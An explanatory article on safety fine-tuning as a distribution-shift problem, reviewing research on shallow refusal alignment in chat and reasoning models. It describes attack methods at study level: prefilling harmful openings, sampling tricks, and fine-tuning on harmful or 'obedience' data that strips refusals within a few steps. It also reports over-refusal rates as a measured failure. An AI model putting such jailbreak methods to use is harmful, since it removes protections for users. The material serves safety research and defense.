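# Does refusal training cover long reasoning? Safety fine-tuning as a distribution shift problem

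## What are refusal training, reasoning traces and distribution shift?

Refusal training is fine-tuning that makes a language model decline harmful requests. Most developers of chat models do some of it before release, and a typical training example is a harmful request followed by a sentence or two of refusal. Reasoning models, which spread after OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024, work through a problem in writing before they answer. This written reasoning is called a reasoning trace, and it often runs to thousands of words. It is unclear whether training on short refusals still works when a model is far into a long trace. The general problem is called distribution shift, which means that a system is used in situations that differ from those it was trained on.

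### How models learn to refuse

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the step. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of next-token probabilities, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out:

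P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to lower the negative logarithm of this quantity over a very large body of text.

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same loss and changes the data. For example, a developer pairs a request for bomb-making instructions with the reply "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that", and training raises the probability of each token in the reply, given all the tokens before it. Lambert explains that developers usually mask the prompt so that only the response tokens count towards the loss. A 50-token refusal therefore provides 50 predictions to learn from, however long the request is. Many refusals are shorter. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) describes a safety dataset that draws every refusal from 20 one-sentence templates, including "I must decline that request."

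Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same request. For the bomb request, the developer supplies a refusal as the preferred response and a harmful answer as the rejected one. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the harmful answer to the refusal. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) ran one pass of supervised fine-tuning on a mix that included refusals and harmless answers, then preference training on responses that the fine-tuned model had produced.

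Reinforcement learning does not need an example answer for the model to copy. The model writes a response to the bomb request, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI computed the score by multiplying a safety score by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. A plainly unsafe response scores zero, and a refusal that offers useful alternatives scores higher than a curt one. OpenAI adopted this method for GPT-5 in place of all-or-nothing refusals. The model still refuses requests it cannot safely answer even in part, so the method counts as refusal training in the broad sense.

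Refusal training is judged by two error rates. Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model fulfills, and over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Either rate is easy to lower if the other is ignored. In the tests of Neuwinger and colleagues, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B fulfilled none of 200 harmful English requests, but it refused 32% of harmless requests in one multilingual test and 45% in another. Qwen3.5-27B had an attack success rate of 0.5% and refused 3.5% of harmless requests in the first multilingual test. The over-refusal figures are probably somewhat too high, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. Some developers instead publish the share of requests that the model handled correctly. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 88.9% refusal or redirection on harmful requests and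 81.5% compliance with harmless ones.

### What a reasoning model adds

A reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, and then a final answer. It generates both in the same way, token by token. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) points out that refusal can be determined anywhere along this trace, whereas in a chat model without a trace it has to be determined before the first token. That token already begins either a refusal ("Sorry") or a compliant answer ("Sure"). The difference matters more because earlier work on chat models found safety training to be shallow, meaning that it mainly changes the first few tokens of a response.

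Developers differ widely in how much of the reasoning trace their safety data cover, and some refusal training extends beyond a single sentence. GPT-OSS-20B went through deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety policies inside its trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues found no documented safety training for two small DeepSeek models in the same study, which learned to reason by imitating about 800,000 samples from a larger model. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes DirectRefusal, a dataset of 1,000 examples in which the entire trace reads "I should not answer this question!" By contrast, Reflection AI included reasoning traces in Beam's safety data, which made up 1.6% of one fine-tuning stage.

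Training can also include reasoning traces without grading them. Yuan and colleagues used graders that read only the prompt and the final response. This kind of reinforcement learning normally changes the probabilities of the trace tokens too, but a careful trace and a reckless one receive the same reward if both end in the same answer.

### States, depth and the formal problem

The unit of analysis is the state, which is the prompt plus every token the model has written so far. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives the standard formulation, in which the model's next token is an action and appending that token produces the next state. Depth is the number of tokens the model has written after the prompt, so at depth 0 the state is the prompt alone.

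Let p_S be the source distribution, meaning the states seen in training, and p_T the target distribution, the states met in use. Write π_θ for the model with parameters θ, and ℓ(π_θ, s) for a penalty on bad next-token behaviour in state s. Training minimises

L_S(θ) = E_{s∼p_S} [ ℓ(π_θ, s) ]

while safety depends on

L_T(θ) = E_{s∼p_T} [ ℓ(π_θ, s) ].

We can infer nothing about L_T from a small L_S without an assumption about how the two distributions are related. The bounds in domain adaptation theory are attempts to state such assumptions explicitly.

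The training method determines p_S. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) stresses that supervised fine-tuning applies its loss to the fixed states of a dataset, whereas reinforcement learning applies its reward to states that the current model reaches itself. Reinforcement learning on long traces therefore does include states deep in a trace. But a model that already turns to refusal early in its trace will seldom get 5,000 tokens into a harmful plan, so it gets little practice at abandoning one at that point.

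Nie also gives some evidence that the source of states matters in itself. Careless fine-tuning had damaged a teacher model, which scored 42.0% on a test of school mathematics. A student model that learned from this teacher on the student's own states scored 46.6%. I would not rely heavily on this result, because the experiment used one very small model and did not involve refusals, and the score fell to 4% in a variant where the teacher guided only single tokens.

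The model also partly creates the target distribution. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) notes that one plausible but wrong token changes the context for everything after it, and that training on the reference text then gives the model little guidance for the state it is actually in. The same problem appeared earlier in robotics. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car that learns from human drivers that braking usually follows braking, so after it brakes once by mistake, it keeps braking. Training also changes which states the model is likely to reach. In *Teaching a Moving Student* (2026), 40 training steps made 99.15% of the partial responses sampled from the initial model less likely.

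### Three kinds of length

Talk of "long context" runs together three things that the definition of depth keeps apart.

A long prompt or conversation does not increase depth. After fifty messages, the next reply still begins at depth 0 because everything earlier, including the model's own replies, is now part of the prompt. Short refusals can therefore cover states late in a conversation. Lambert describes a common practice of counting the loss only on the last reply of a conversation. Reflection AI did this for Beam's safety data, where some examples had harmful turns earlier in the conversation. The model then learns to refuse late in a conversation but at shallow depth.

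A long reasoning trace means the final answer starts at a greater depth. If a model reasons for 8,000 tokens and then refuses, the refusal starts at depth 8,000, even though it is the first line of the answer. A chat model without a trace starts its answer at depth 0, but a reasoning model starts it thousands of tokens later, so a finding about depth 0 may not hold for the start of the answer, or the reverse.

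A long final answer also raises the depth, whether or not a reasoning trace comes before it. The answer's tokens go straight to the user, so if a model begins an essay harmlessly and turns harmful at depth 1,500, the user has already received harmful text by the time the model could stop.

### Is this covariate shift?

Covariate shift is the mildest form of distribution shift. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) defines it as a shift in which the distribution of inputs differs between training and test, p_S(x) ≠ p_T(x), but the distribution of outputs given an input stays the same, p_S(y | x) = p_T(y | x). *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives the example of two hospitals that treat different mixes of patients, although the link between symptoms and disease is the same in both.

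Such shifts already affect language models at depth 0. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct fulfilled none of the 200 harmful requests in English but 13.7% of the translated versions. Only the inputs had changed, since the right response to a harmful request does not depend on its language.

Whether the covariate shift assumption holds for reasoning traces depends on what counts as the input. *CPGD* (2025) distinguishes a token-level formulation, where the state includes the tokens written so far, from a response-level one, where the state is the prompt alone. If the input is the prompt alone, the assumption fails, because the right next step depends on what the trace already contains. If the trace has drifted into planning something harmful, the model should abandon the plan, and *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes training examples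 built for this case. If the trace has established that an alarming request is innocent, the model should go on and help. The assumption is much more plausible when the input also includes the tokens written so far, because what a model ought to write after a given text does not depend on whether that text arose in training or in use.

Even then, the assumption that the right behaviour in a given state stays the same can fail, because developers revise their rules. Yuan and colleagues report that when OpenAI moved away from flat refusals, some requests that had called for a refusal came to call for a high-level overview. Data from before the revision therefore carry wrong labels for those requests. Developers may also disagree about what counts as right inside a trace. If a model sets out dangerous details in its reasoning and then refuses, some may call that a failure and others not. Grading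 only the answer doesn't settle this, so there is no fixed right behaviour for the assumption to hold constant.

The definition of covariate shift doesn't specify how far apart the inputs may lie. Describing that requires the support of a distribution, which is the set of states to which it gives non-zero probability. *Nearest Neighbor-based Importance Weighting* (2021) notes that if source and target have nothing in common, and nothing else is known to link them, the source generally provides no information about the target. The strict definition of support fits language models badly, because a finite dataset supports only the states that occur in it, while a model that samples freely gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text. Researchers therefore often use the term loosely. For example, *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes long responses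 drifting away from a teacher model's "typical support".

KL divergence measures the distance between two distributions P and Q as

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_x P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ).

KL(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q are equal, and it is not symmetric. It is infinite if P gives any probability to a state that has zero probability under Q.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 10,000 refusals of 50 tokens each, with no reasoning traces, and the deployed model then writes 8,000-token traces before it answers. These numbers are invented. The model predicts the first token of a response at depth 0 and the fiftieth at depth 49, so refusal supervision is distributed across depths as follows.

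| Depth | What the deployed model writes there | Supervised refusal predictions at each depth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 49 | the opening of the trace | 10,000 |
| 50 to 7,999 | the rest of the trace | 0 |
| 8,000 | the first token of the final answer | 0 |

The training data cover 50 of the trace's 8,000 depths, or 0.6%. Ten times as many refusals of the same kind would raise the first row to 100,000 but leave both zeros unchanged. If we consider only depth and treat each distribution as uniform over its range, KL(source‖target) is log(8,000/50), about 5.1. KL(target‖source), which measures how well the training data cover deployment, is infinite.

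Even the first row overstates how well the training data cover deployment. At depth 20, a training example contains twenty tokens of apology, while the deployed model has written the opening of an analysis, so the states differ even though the depth is the same. Training on ten thousand predictions at depth 20 teaches the model how to finish a refusal it has already begun. The bare prompt is the only state that training and deployment are sure to share, and only if the prompts match.

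Covering depth alone would be easy. Adding 100 refusals that each follow an 8,000-token trace would put at least 100 supervised predictions at every depth in the table, and their traces would contain 800,000 tokens, compared with 500,000 in all the short refusals. But they would cover only 100 of an enormous number of possible traces. Real datasets are larger than the invented one but comparable in scale. The fine-tuning mix for Olmo 3, as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces it, has about 60,000 safety examples among 2.1 million.

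A zero in the table means that no training example bears directly on that depth, but training can still affect behavior there because the same parameters produce the tokens at every depth. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) reports that a language model given 100-token openings with the words shuffled, quite unlike its training text, still continued with fairly good prose. That experiment tested fluency, and refusal may well be more fragile. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) note in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can do equally well on their training data and still behave differently outside it. The table therefore cannot show whether refusal carries over to depth 5,000, which has to be measured.

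## Does refusal training change only the first few tokens of a response?

In the chat models of 2023 and 2024, refusal training mainly changed the first few tokens of a response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) documented this pattern in two small open models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, and called it shallow safety alignment. Later studies find much the same pattern in newer chat models, but training a model to reason about safety before it answers can spread the change much further into the response.

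The experiments compare a base model, which has only been pretrained, with an aligned version that has also had refusal training and other fine-tuning. Most of them use HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 graded each response for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and Qi and colleagues counted only a 5 as harmful, so the figures below leave out less harmful responses.

### A refusal phrase makes a base model nearly safe

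Aligned models begin refusals with stock phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the HEx-PHI instructions, and the aligned Gemma model began with "I am unable" on 96.7%. When Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 harmful requests from another benchmark, every refusal started with the token "I" (*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*).

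When Qi and colleagues began the base models' responses with phrases of this kind and let the models continue, the share of harmful responses fell steeply.

| Opening given to the base model | Llama-2-7B, harmful | Gemma-7B, harmful |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
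| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

In ordinary text, people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom go on to do what they have just declined, and a base model already reproduces this pattern after pretraining. Refusal training could therefore work by making a refusal phrase very likely, without changing the model's predictions for later tokens. The table covers only base models, so it does not show whether refusal training works this way or changes every position.

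Gu and colleagues built a defense on the same pattern. They collected refusals from an aligned model, counted the first tokens, and then drew the first token of every new response from that list. They report that this made four aligned models substantially less harmful under attack while preserving their usefulness. The token "I" can begin a helpful answer as well as a refusal, which probably explains why the models stayed useful.

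### The aligned and base models differ most at the start

To find out where alignment had changed the models, Qi and colleagues needed harmful answers to measure them on. A jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote one for each of the 330 instructions. At each position k of an answer, both models received the request x and the answer's earlier tokens y_{<k}, and the researchers computed how far apart their next-token predictions were:

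KL( π_aligned(· | x, y_{<k}) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_{<k}) )

For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement on Llama 3.1 8B and found a divergence of about 1.8 at the early positions and about 0.5 at the late ones. So the later predictions also changed, but less than the early ones.

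KL divergence does not show, however, whether a change makes a model safer or more harmful, a caveat that Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) added in the conference version of their paper. Suppose a base model gives 1% probability to a token that begins a refusal and 99% to one that begins a harmful answer, and alignment swaps the two. The divergence is 4.5, and it would also be 4.5 if training had made the opposite swap and turned a safe model into a harmful one.

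A low divergence can also hide an important change. Suppose, using invented numbers, that at every token of a harmful answer the base model has a 0.1% chance of turning to a refusal and the aligned model has a 2% chance. If the models are otherwise identical, the divergence at each token is about 0.04, which would barely show on a graph. Over 100 tokens, though, the chance of turning to a refusal is about 10% for the base model and 87% for the aligned model. A low divergence at late positions is therefore weak evidence that a model won't refuse there.

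Some of the early peak probably has little to do with refusal. Bach and colleagues counted the tokens that the base model favored more than the aligned model did. In harmful contexts the count fell from 45 at the first positions to 35 after position 15, and in harmless ones it fell from 30 to 25. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words. The base model was Llama 3.1 and the aligned model was Llama 3, so part of the difference may also come from the change of version. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work by Lin and colleagues, which found that the difference between base and aligned models also shrinks at later positions outside safety. Alignment appears to change how a chat model opens its answers in general, including refusals.

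### Once past the opening, the model often complies

A behavioral test avoids the problem of interpreting KL divergence. Qi and colleagues prefilled the aligned models' responses with the first k tokens of each harmful answer and let the models continue. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, attack success rose from near zero with no prefill to 42.1% with 5 prefilled tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40.

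About three quarters of the rise came with the first five prefilled tokens, and doubling the prefill from 20 to 40 tokens made almost no difference, as we would expect if refusal depends mostly on the opening. Still, 43% of the responses did not receive the top harmfulness score even after 40 tokens of harmful text. Some of these may be late refusals, and others may be poor or mild answers. Running the base model on the same prefills would help separate the effect of alignment from other causes.

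The test conditions probably raised the rates. Qi and colleagues left out the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), which they note generally raises attack success. The prefilled text also came from another model. Llama-2-7B-Chat would almost never write those 40 tokens itself, so the test puts it in states that neither refusal training nor ordinary use is likely to reach. This is a fair test of coverage, but it differs from long reasoning, where a model 5,000 tokens into a trace is continuing its own text.

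Another experiment partly answers this objection. Qi and colleagues sampled responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat under many sampling settings, with no prefill, and kept the most harmful response to each request. The model reached the harmful states by itself, producing a harmful response to 54.9% of the requests in HEx-PHI. Qi and colleagues think that unusual settings sometimes make the model leave out its refusal phrase, after which nothing stops it. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the success rate alone where in each response the model went wrong.

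### Fine-tuning removes refusal quickly, and protecting five tokens helps

If refusal depends on a few early predictions, further training should be able to undo it quickly. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% before fine-tuning to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss and gradients were largest at the first few tokens, where the fine-tuned model also diverged most from the aligned one.

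Harmless data had a weaker effect of the same kind. Attack success reached 22.1% after ten steps of training on a dataset of summarized conversations, and only 25.5% after more than 600 steps. Qi and colleagues suggest that the aligned model tends to open with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the training examples start directly with the answer. Correcting this mismatch requires large updates to the first tokens, which may also damage the refusal phrases.

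These measurements show that refusal and the early predictions change together. To test whether the early predictions matter causally, Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning loss so that it resists movement away from the aligned model, with a separate strength β_t at each position t:

L(θ) = E [ − Σ_t (2/β_t) · log σ( β_t · log( π_θ(y_t | x, y_{<t}) / π_aligned(y_t | x, y_{<t}) ) ) ]

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}). The gradient of this loss equals the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by a weight:

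w_t = 2σ( β_t · log( π_aligned(y_t | x, y_{<t}) / π_θ(y_t | x, y_{<t}) ) )

When fine-tuning starts, the two models are identical and the weight is 1. As fine-tuning makes a token more likely than it was in the aligned model, the weight falls, and a larger β_t makes it fall faster. If a token becomes ten times as likely, the weight is about 0.02 with β_t = 2 and about 0.89 with β_t = 0.1. Qi and colleagues set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second through fifth, and 0.1 for all later ones.

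They compared this setting with uniform constraints on Llama-2-7B-Chat. In the "obedience" column below, the model was fine-tuned to present itself as absolutely obedient. The last column gives accuracy on school mathematics after harmless fine-tuning on that subject. Accuracy before this fine-tuning was 25.5%.

| Constraint | Attack success after harmful examples | Attack success after obedience training | Mathematics accuracy |
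|---|---|---|---|
| none | 88.9% | 79.5% | 41.7% |
| 0.1 at every token | 86.2% | 41.6% | 39.4% |
| 0.5 at every token | 7.2% | 17.1% | 34.8% |
| 2 at every token | 0.5% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| strong on the first five, weak later | 4.6% | 8.1% | 37.4% |

Protecting the first five tokens from change during mathematics training preserved most refusals and most of the training's benefit. After Gemma was trained on harmful examples, attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time with the same constraint and 81.6% without it. This is the best causal evidence in the paper that early tokens determine whether a model refuses ordinary requests.

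This experiment does not show that only the first few tokens matter. A moderate constraint at every position also kept attack success low, with some loss of performance in mathematics. Strongly constraining only the later tokens would have tested this more directly. The result also depends on raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Qi and colleagues did this because the weight is 1 at first, which makes the earliest steps as damaging as in ordinary fine-tuning. Without the gradual increase, attack success was 29.1% after the harmful examples and 69.6% after the obedience training.

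### Newer chat models still depend on their openings

Llama 2 and Gemma date from 2023 and early 2024, but two later studies suggest that their successors behave similarly. Bach and colleagues reached 47.5% attack success on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a prefill of only four tokens. When they penalized the base model's preferred tokens at every step of generation, attack success fell to 0.2%, and most ability benchmarks changed by no more than a point or two. Divergence from the base model stayed between 6 and 10 throughout the response. In this case, higher divergence at late positions was associated with safer behavior.

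*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) protects particular tokens, rather than token positions, during fine-tuning. It selects the tokens that show the largest safety-related differences between an aligned model and a comparison model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the top ten include "I", "can", "'t", "fulfill", "request" and "assist", and the list for Gemma-2-9B is similar. These words are typical of the stock refusal sentence, which was evidently still prominent in both models.

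Some recent papers treat shallow alignment as settled. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) calls post-training alignment "fundamentally shallow" and cites evidence including that ten adversarial examples can undo it and that it depends on a small fraction of neurons. These findings suggest that refusal is fragile, but they do not show that training changes only the first few tokens, since a behavior could depend on few neurons and still operate throughout a response. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes more cautiously that the evidence fits shallow alignment in selected models and settings but does not establish that post-training changes only style.

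The weakness may also depend less on position in the response than on what the model has most recently written. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured how much probability two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, gave to each next token of a prepared response. After the first few tokens, the probability rose sharply and then leveled off, whether the response was a refusal or a harmful answer. The models tended to continue whatever had begun. Lyu and colleagues also found that a short harmful passage could turn an aligned model's response harmful even after a long stretch of refusal, so a safe opening offers limited protection.

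A model may still represent a text as harmful even when it fails to act on that information. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations, can detect a safety signal that does not vary with how far into the response it is measured. If so, shallowness describes these models' behavior more than the information they contain.

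Qi and colleagues never claimed that shallow alignment explains every weakness, and they state this in the conference version of their paper. Their coauthor Prateek Mittal said in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment is necessary but not sufficient for more robust defenses.

### Training methods differ, but not always in depth

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared supervised fine-tuning with two alternatives, starting from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. One alternative adds a chain of reasoning before each safety decision in the training data, and the other is ORPO, a form of preference training. WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT contain harmful requests, many of them disguised, and XSTest contains harmless requests that look alarming. Each cell gives the results for Llama, Gemma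 and Qwen in that order.

| Training | WildJailbreak, attack success (%) | StrongREJECT, attack success (%) | XSTest, over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 55.5 / 59.1 / 51.2 | 65.5 / 72.1 / 33.3 | 6.0 / 0.4 / 17.2 |
| supervised fine-tuning | 47.8 / 44.2 / 35.3 | 34.3 / 31.0 / 7.4 | 59.6 / 36.0 / 62.4 |
| the same with reasoning | 45.3 / 38.6 / 36.6 | 6.7 / 7.9 / 4.3 | 42.8 / 0.8 / 24.0 |
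| ORPO | 21.8 / 3.4 / 18.8 | 1.2 / 0.0 / 3.8 | 34.4 / 31.6 / 32.0 |

Plain supervised fine-tuning did worst overall, leaving many attacks successful and making the models refuse many harmless requests. Adding reasoning reduced over-refusal in all three models and cut attack success on StrongREJECT, but it helped little on WildJailbreak. ORPO had the lowest attack success in every comparison, though its lead on StrongREJECT with Qwen was negligible. ORPO's advantage may come partly from its data, because the method needs pairs of responses and therefore used a different set of 11,179 prompts.

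Nguyen and colleagues studied how refusal is distributed over the network's internal components, so despite the title, they did not measure depth in the sense used here. In Llama and Qwen, the internal signal that separates harmful from harmless prompts peaked in the middle layers after supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, but grew gradually from layer to layer after training with reasoning. Layers are stages in the computation of a single token, so a refusal that draws on all of them could still affect only the first token of a response. These results therefore neither confirm nor contradict Qi and colleagues, but they do show that the training method can matter a great deal even when the safety prompts are much the same.

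### Training a model to deliberate moves the change deeper

The clearest exceptions to shallowness come from models that reason about safety in writing. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards for safety reasoning. It uses the same per-token comparison as Qi and colleagues and reports that KL divergence on safety data stays high through both the reasoning and the final answer. The divergence stays very low on general data, so the training did not simply change the model's style everywhere. This is good evidence that refusal training can change predictions well past the first few tokens, but KL divergence cannot show whether the model would abandon a harmful line of reasoning halfway through.

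In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to assess the user's intent, write down a decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. In one version, a simple rule rewarded the model when its decision matched the known nature of the conversation. They also trained both models with other methods on the same data, and tested all the resulting models on harmful requests spread over several turns.

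| Method | Llama, safe responses | Qwen, safe responses | Llama, over-refusal | Qwen, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original model | 59.9% | 46.1% | 10.0% | 7.2% |
| supervised fine-tuning | 75.9% | 59.9% | 14.0% | 17.6% |
| preference training | 69.4% | 80.2% | 10.4% | 26.0% |
| written decision, prompt only | 66.3% | 71.8% | 8.0% | 14.8% |
| written decision, reinforcement learning | 90.4% | 93.4% | 20.4% | 26.4% |

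Supervised fine-tuning did better than preference training on Llama and worse on Qwen, so neither has a general advantage here. Reinforcement learning did best on both models, but it also benefited from the written decision. On Qwen, just asking for a written decision in the prompt accounted for more than half of the improvement.

Ma and colleagues then measured how much reinforcement learning changed the model's predictions at each token position. The first tokens no longer stood out, as the changes were spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. But the short written decision still controlled most of what followed. When the researchers overwrote it, the reply became safer or less safe to match the new decision. A forced decision to refuse produced a safe reply every time, even before reinforcement learning. The opening "I apologize, but I cannot" had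 a similar effect on the base models Qi and colleagues studied, although the decision comes later in the response.

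## Why does the training signal fade after the first tokens?

Researchers have offered three main explanations for shallow safety alignment. First, a model that refuses immediately rarely generates part of a harmful answer, so it is rarely trained to abandon one. Second, the first tokens often determine whether a response will be harmful, and when they do, changing later tokens would not improve its score. Third, once a refusal has begun, a pretrained model can already predict much of the rest. These explanations are compatible, but they apply to different training methods, and the mathematical ones rest on assumptions that real models meet only approximately.

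### A model that refuses at once gets little practice in harmful states

Qi and colleagues suggested the simplest explanation, that training rarely includes responses that start with harmful instructions and then refuse. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates responses that people wrote, and people do not naturally write this way. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses, and a model that has learned to refuse immediately hardly ever writes a harmful opening.

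The training signal shrinks quickly as harmful responses become rare. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of responses to each request, and training compares each response's reward with the group average. If every response earns the same reward, the group provides no signal. Suppose each group has eight responses and the grader marks each one as safe or harmful. If the model complies 10% of the time, 57% of groups contain at least one harmful response. Once compliance has fallen to 0.1%, only 0.8% of groups do.

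*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reports something similar from real training runs. When the researchers trained a reasoning model on harmful requests alone, the reward soon stopped rising, the responses became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests too. They got a better balance by adding harmless requests with a separate reward for helpfulness. This mix gives the model an incentive to keep reasoning but does not necessarily lead it into harmful states.

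Fully trained reasoning models also seem to visit such states rarely. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* reports a test of four open models, including Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, on 1,000 harmful requests. An automatic moderation tool scored the trace and the final answer separately. Most traces fell into the least harmful of five bands. More harmful traces tended to come with more harmful answers, so the models seldom recovered. This fits the sampling explanation, although the requests that produced harmful traces may have been the hardest to recognize as harmful.

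If lack of practice is the problem, one remedy is to start the model's training responses from flawed reasoning, as in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025).

### Once harm is settled, later tokens get no gradient

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives a mathematical explanation for training that lowers a model's expected harm. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Let y = (y₁, …, y_T) be a response to a fixed prompt, and let Harm(y) be its harm score, between 0 and 1. Training minimizes

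λ · E[Harm(y)] + KL(P_θ ‖ P_base)

where λ sets how strongly training penalizes harm, and the second term keeps the model close to the base model.

The central quantity is the conditional expected harm:

h_t = E[ Harm(y) | y₁, …, y_t ]

This is the average harm score over all the ways the current model might finish the response after its first t tokens. So h₀ is the model's average harm score on this prompt, and h_T is the harm score of the finished response.

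Each new token can move this forecast up or down. Write the change as Δ_t = h_t − h_{t−1}. Given the earlier tokens, the average change is zero, because h_{t−1} is already an average over every possible next token. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. Adding up the changes gives

Harm(y) = h₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T.

Young defines the harm information at position t as I_t = E[Δ_t²], the average squared change in the forecast. Changes at different positions are uncorrelated, so the values of I_t add up to the total variance of the harm score. The harm horizon is the smallest position k after which I_t is always 0. Equivalently, the first k tokens determine the harm score of any response the model would write.

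The gradient result follows in four steps.

1. A standard identity turns the gradient of an average into an average that the model can estimate from its own responses: ∇E[Harm(y)] = E[ Harm(y) · ∇log P_θ(y) ].
2. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Position t therefore contributes E[Harm(y) · s_t], where s_t = ∇log P_θ(y_t | y_{<t}) is called the score.
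3. The probabilities of all possible next tokens always add up to 1, so the score averages zero given the earlier tokens.
4. Now replace Harm(y) with h₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T. The constant h₀ drops out because the score averages zero. Changes before position t drop out for the same reason, since the earlier tokens have already fixed them. Changes after position t drop out because they average zero once y_t is known. Only Δ_t remains.

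The contribution of position t is therefore

G_t = E_{y<t} [ Cov( h_t, s_t | y_{<t} ) ].

This covariance measures how strongly the choice of token at position t is linked to the expected harm after that token. Past the harm horizon, h_t is the same whichever token comes next, so the covariance is zero and G_t = 0.

The signal can fade even without a sharp horizon. Young also proves that ‖G_t‖² ≤ I_t · F, where F is an upper limit on the average squared size of the score, so the gradient is weak at any position with little harm information. The KL penalty also pulls every position towards the base model. For small λ, Young finds that the divergence at each position is at most proportional to λ²I_t, which would explain why the measured KL divergence peaks at the first tokens.

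### A toy case with two decisions

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first token starts a compliant response with probability 0.1 and a refusal with probability 0.9. The finished response is harmful with probability 0.98 if the model began to comply and 0.01 if it began to refuse.

Average harm is 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.107. The harm score is either 0 or 1, so its variance is 0.107 × 0.893 = 0.0956. The first token moves the forecast to either 0.98 or 0.01, so its harm information is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.98 − 0.01)² = 0.0847, about 89% of the variance.

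We can see where training would act by giving each decision its own parameter, the log-odds of the more harmful option. The table shows how fast average harm changes with each parameter, first for the model above and then for one whose compliance rate has fallen to 0.001.

| Decision | Gradient, compliance 0.1 | Share of variance | Gradient, compliance 0.001 | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
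| first token: comply or refuse | 0.0873 | 88.6% | 0.00097 | 8.7% |
| after refusing: turn harmful or stay safe | 0.0089 | 9.3% | 0.0099 | 91.2% |
| after complying: continue or turn back | 0.0020 | 2.1% | 0.00002 | 0.2% |

At the start of training, the gradient on the opening token is about 45 times the gradient on turning back after a harmful opening. As the model learns to refuse, the gradient on turning back falls a hundredfold.

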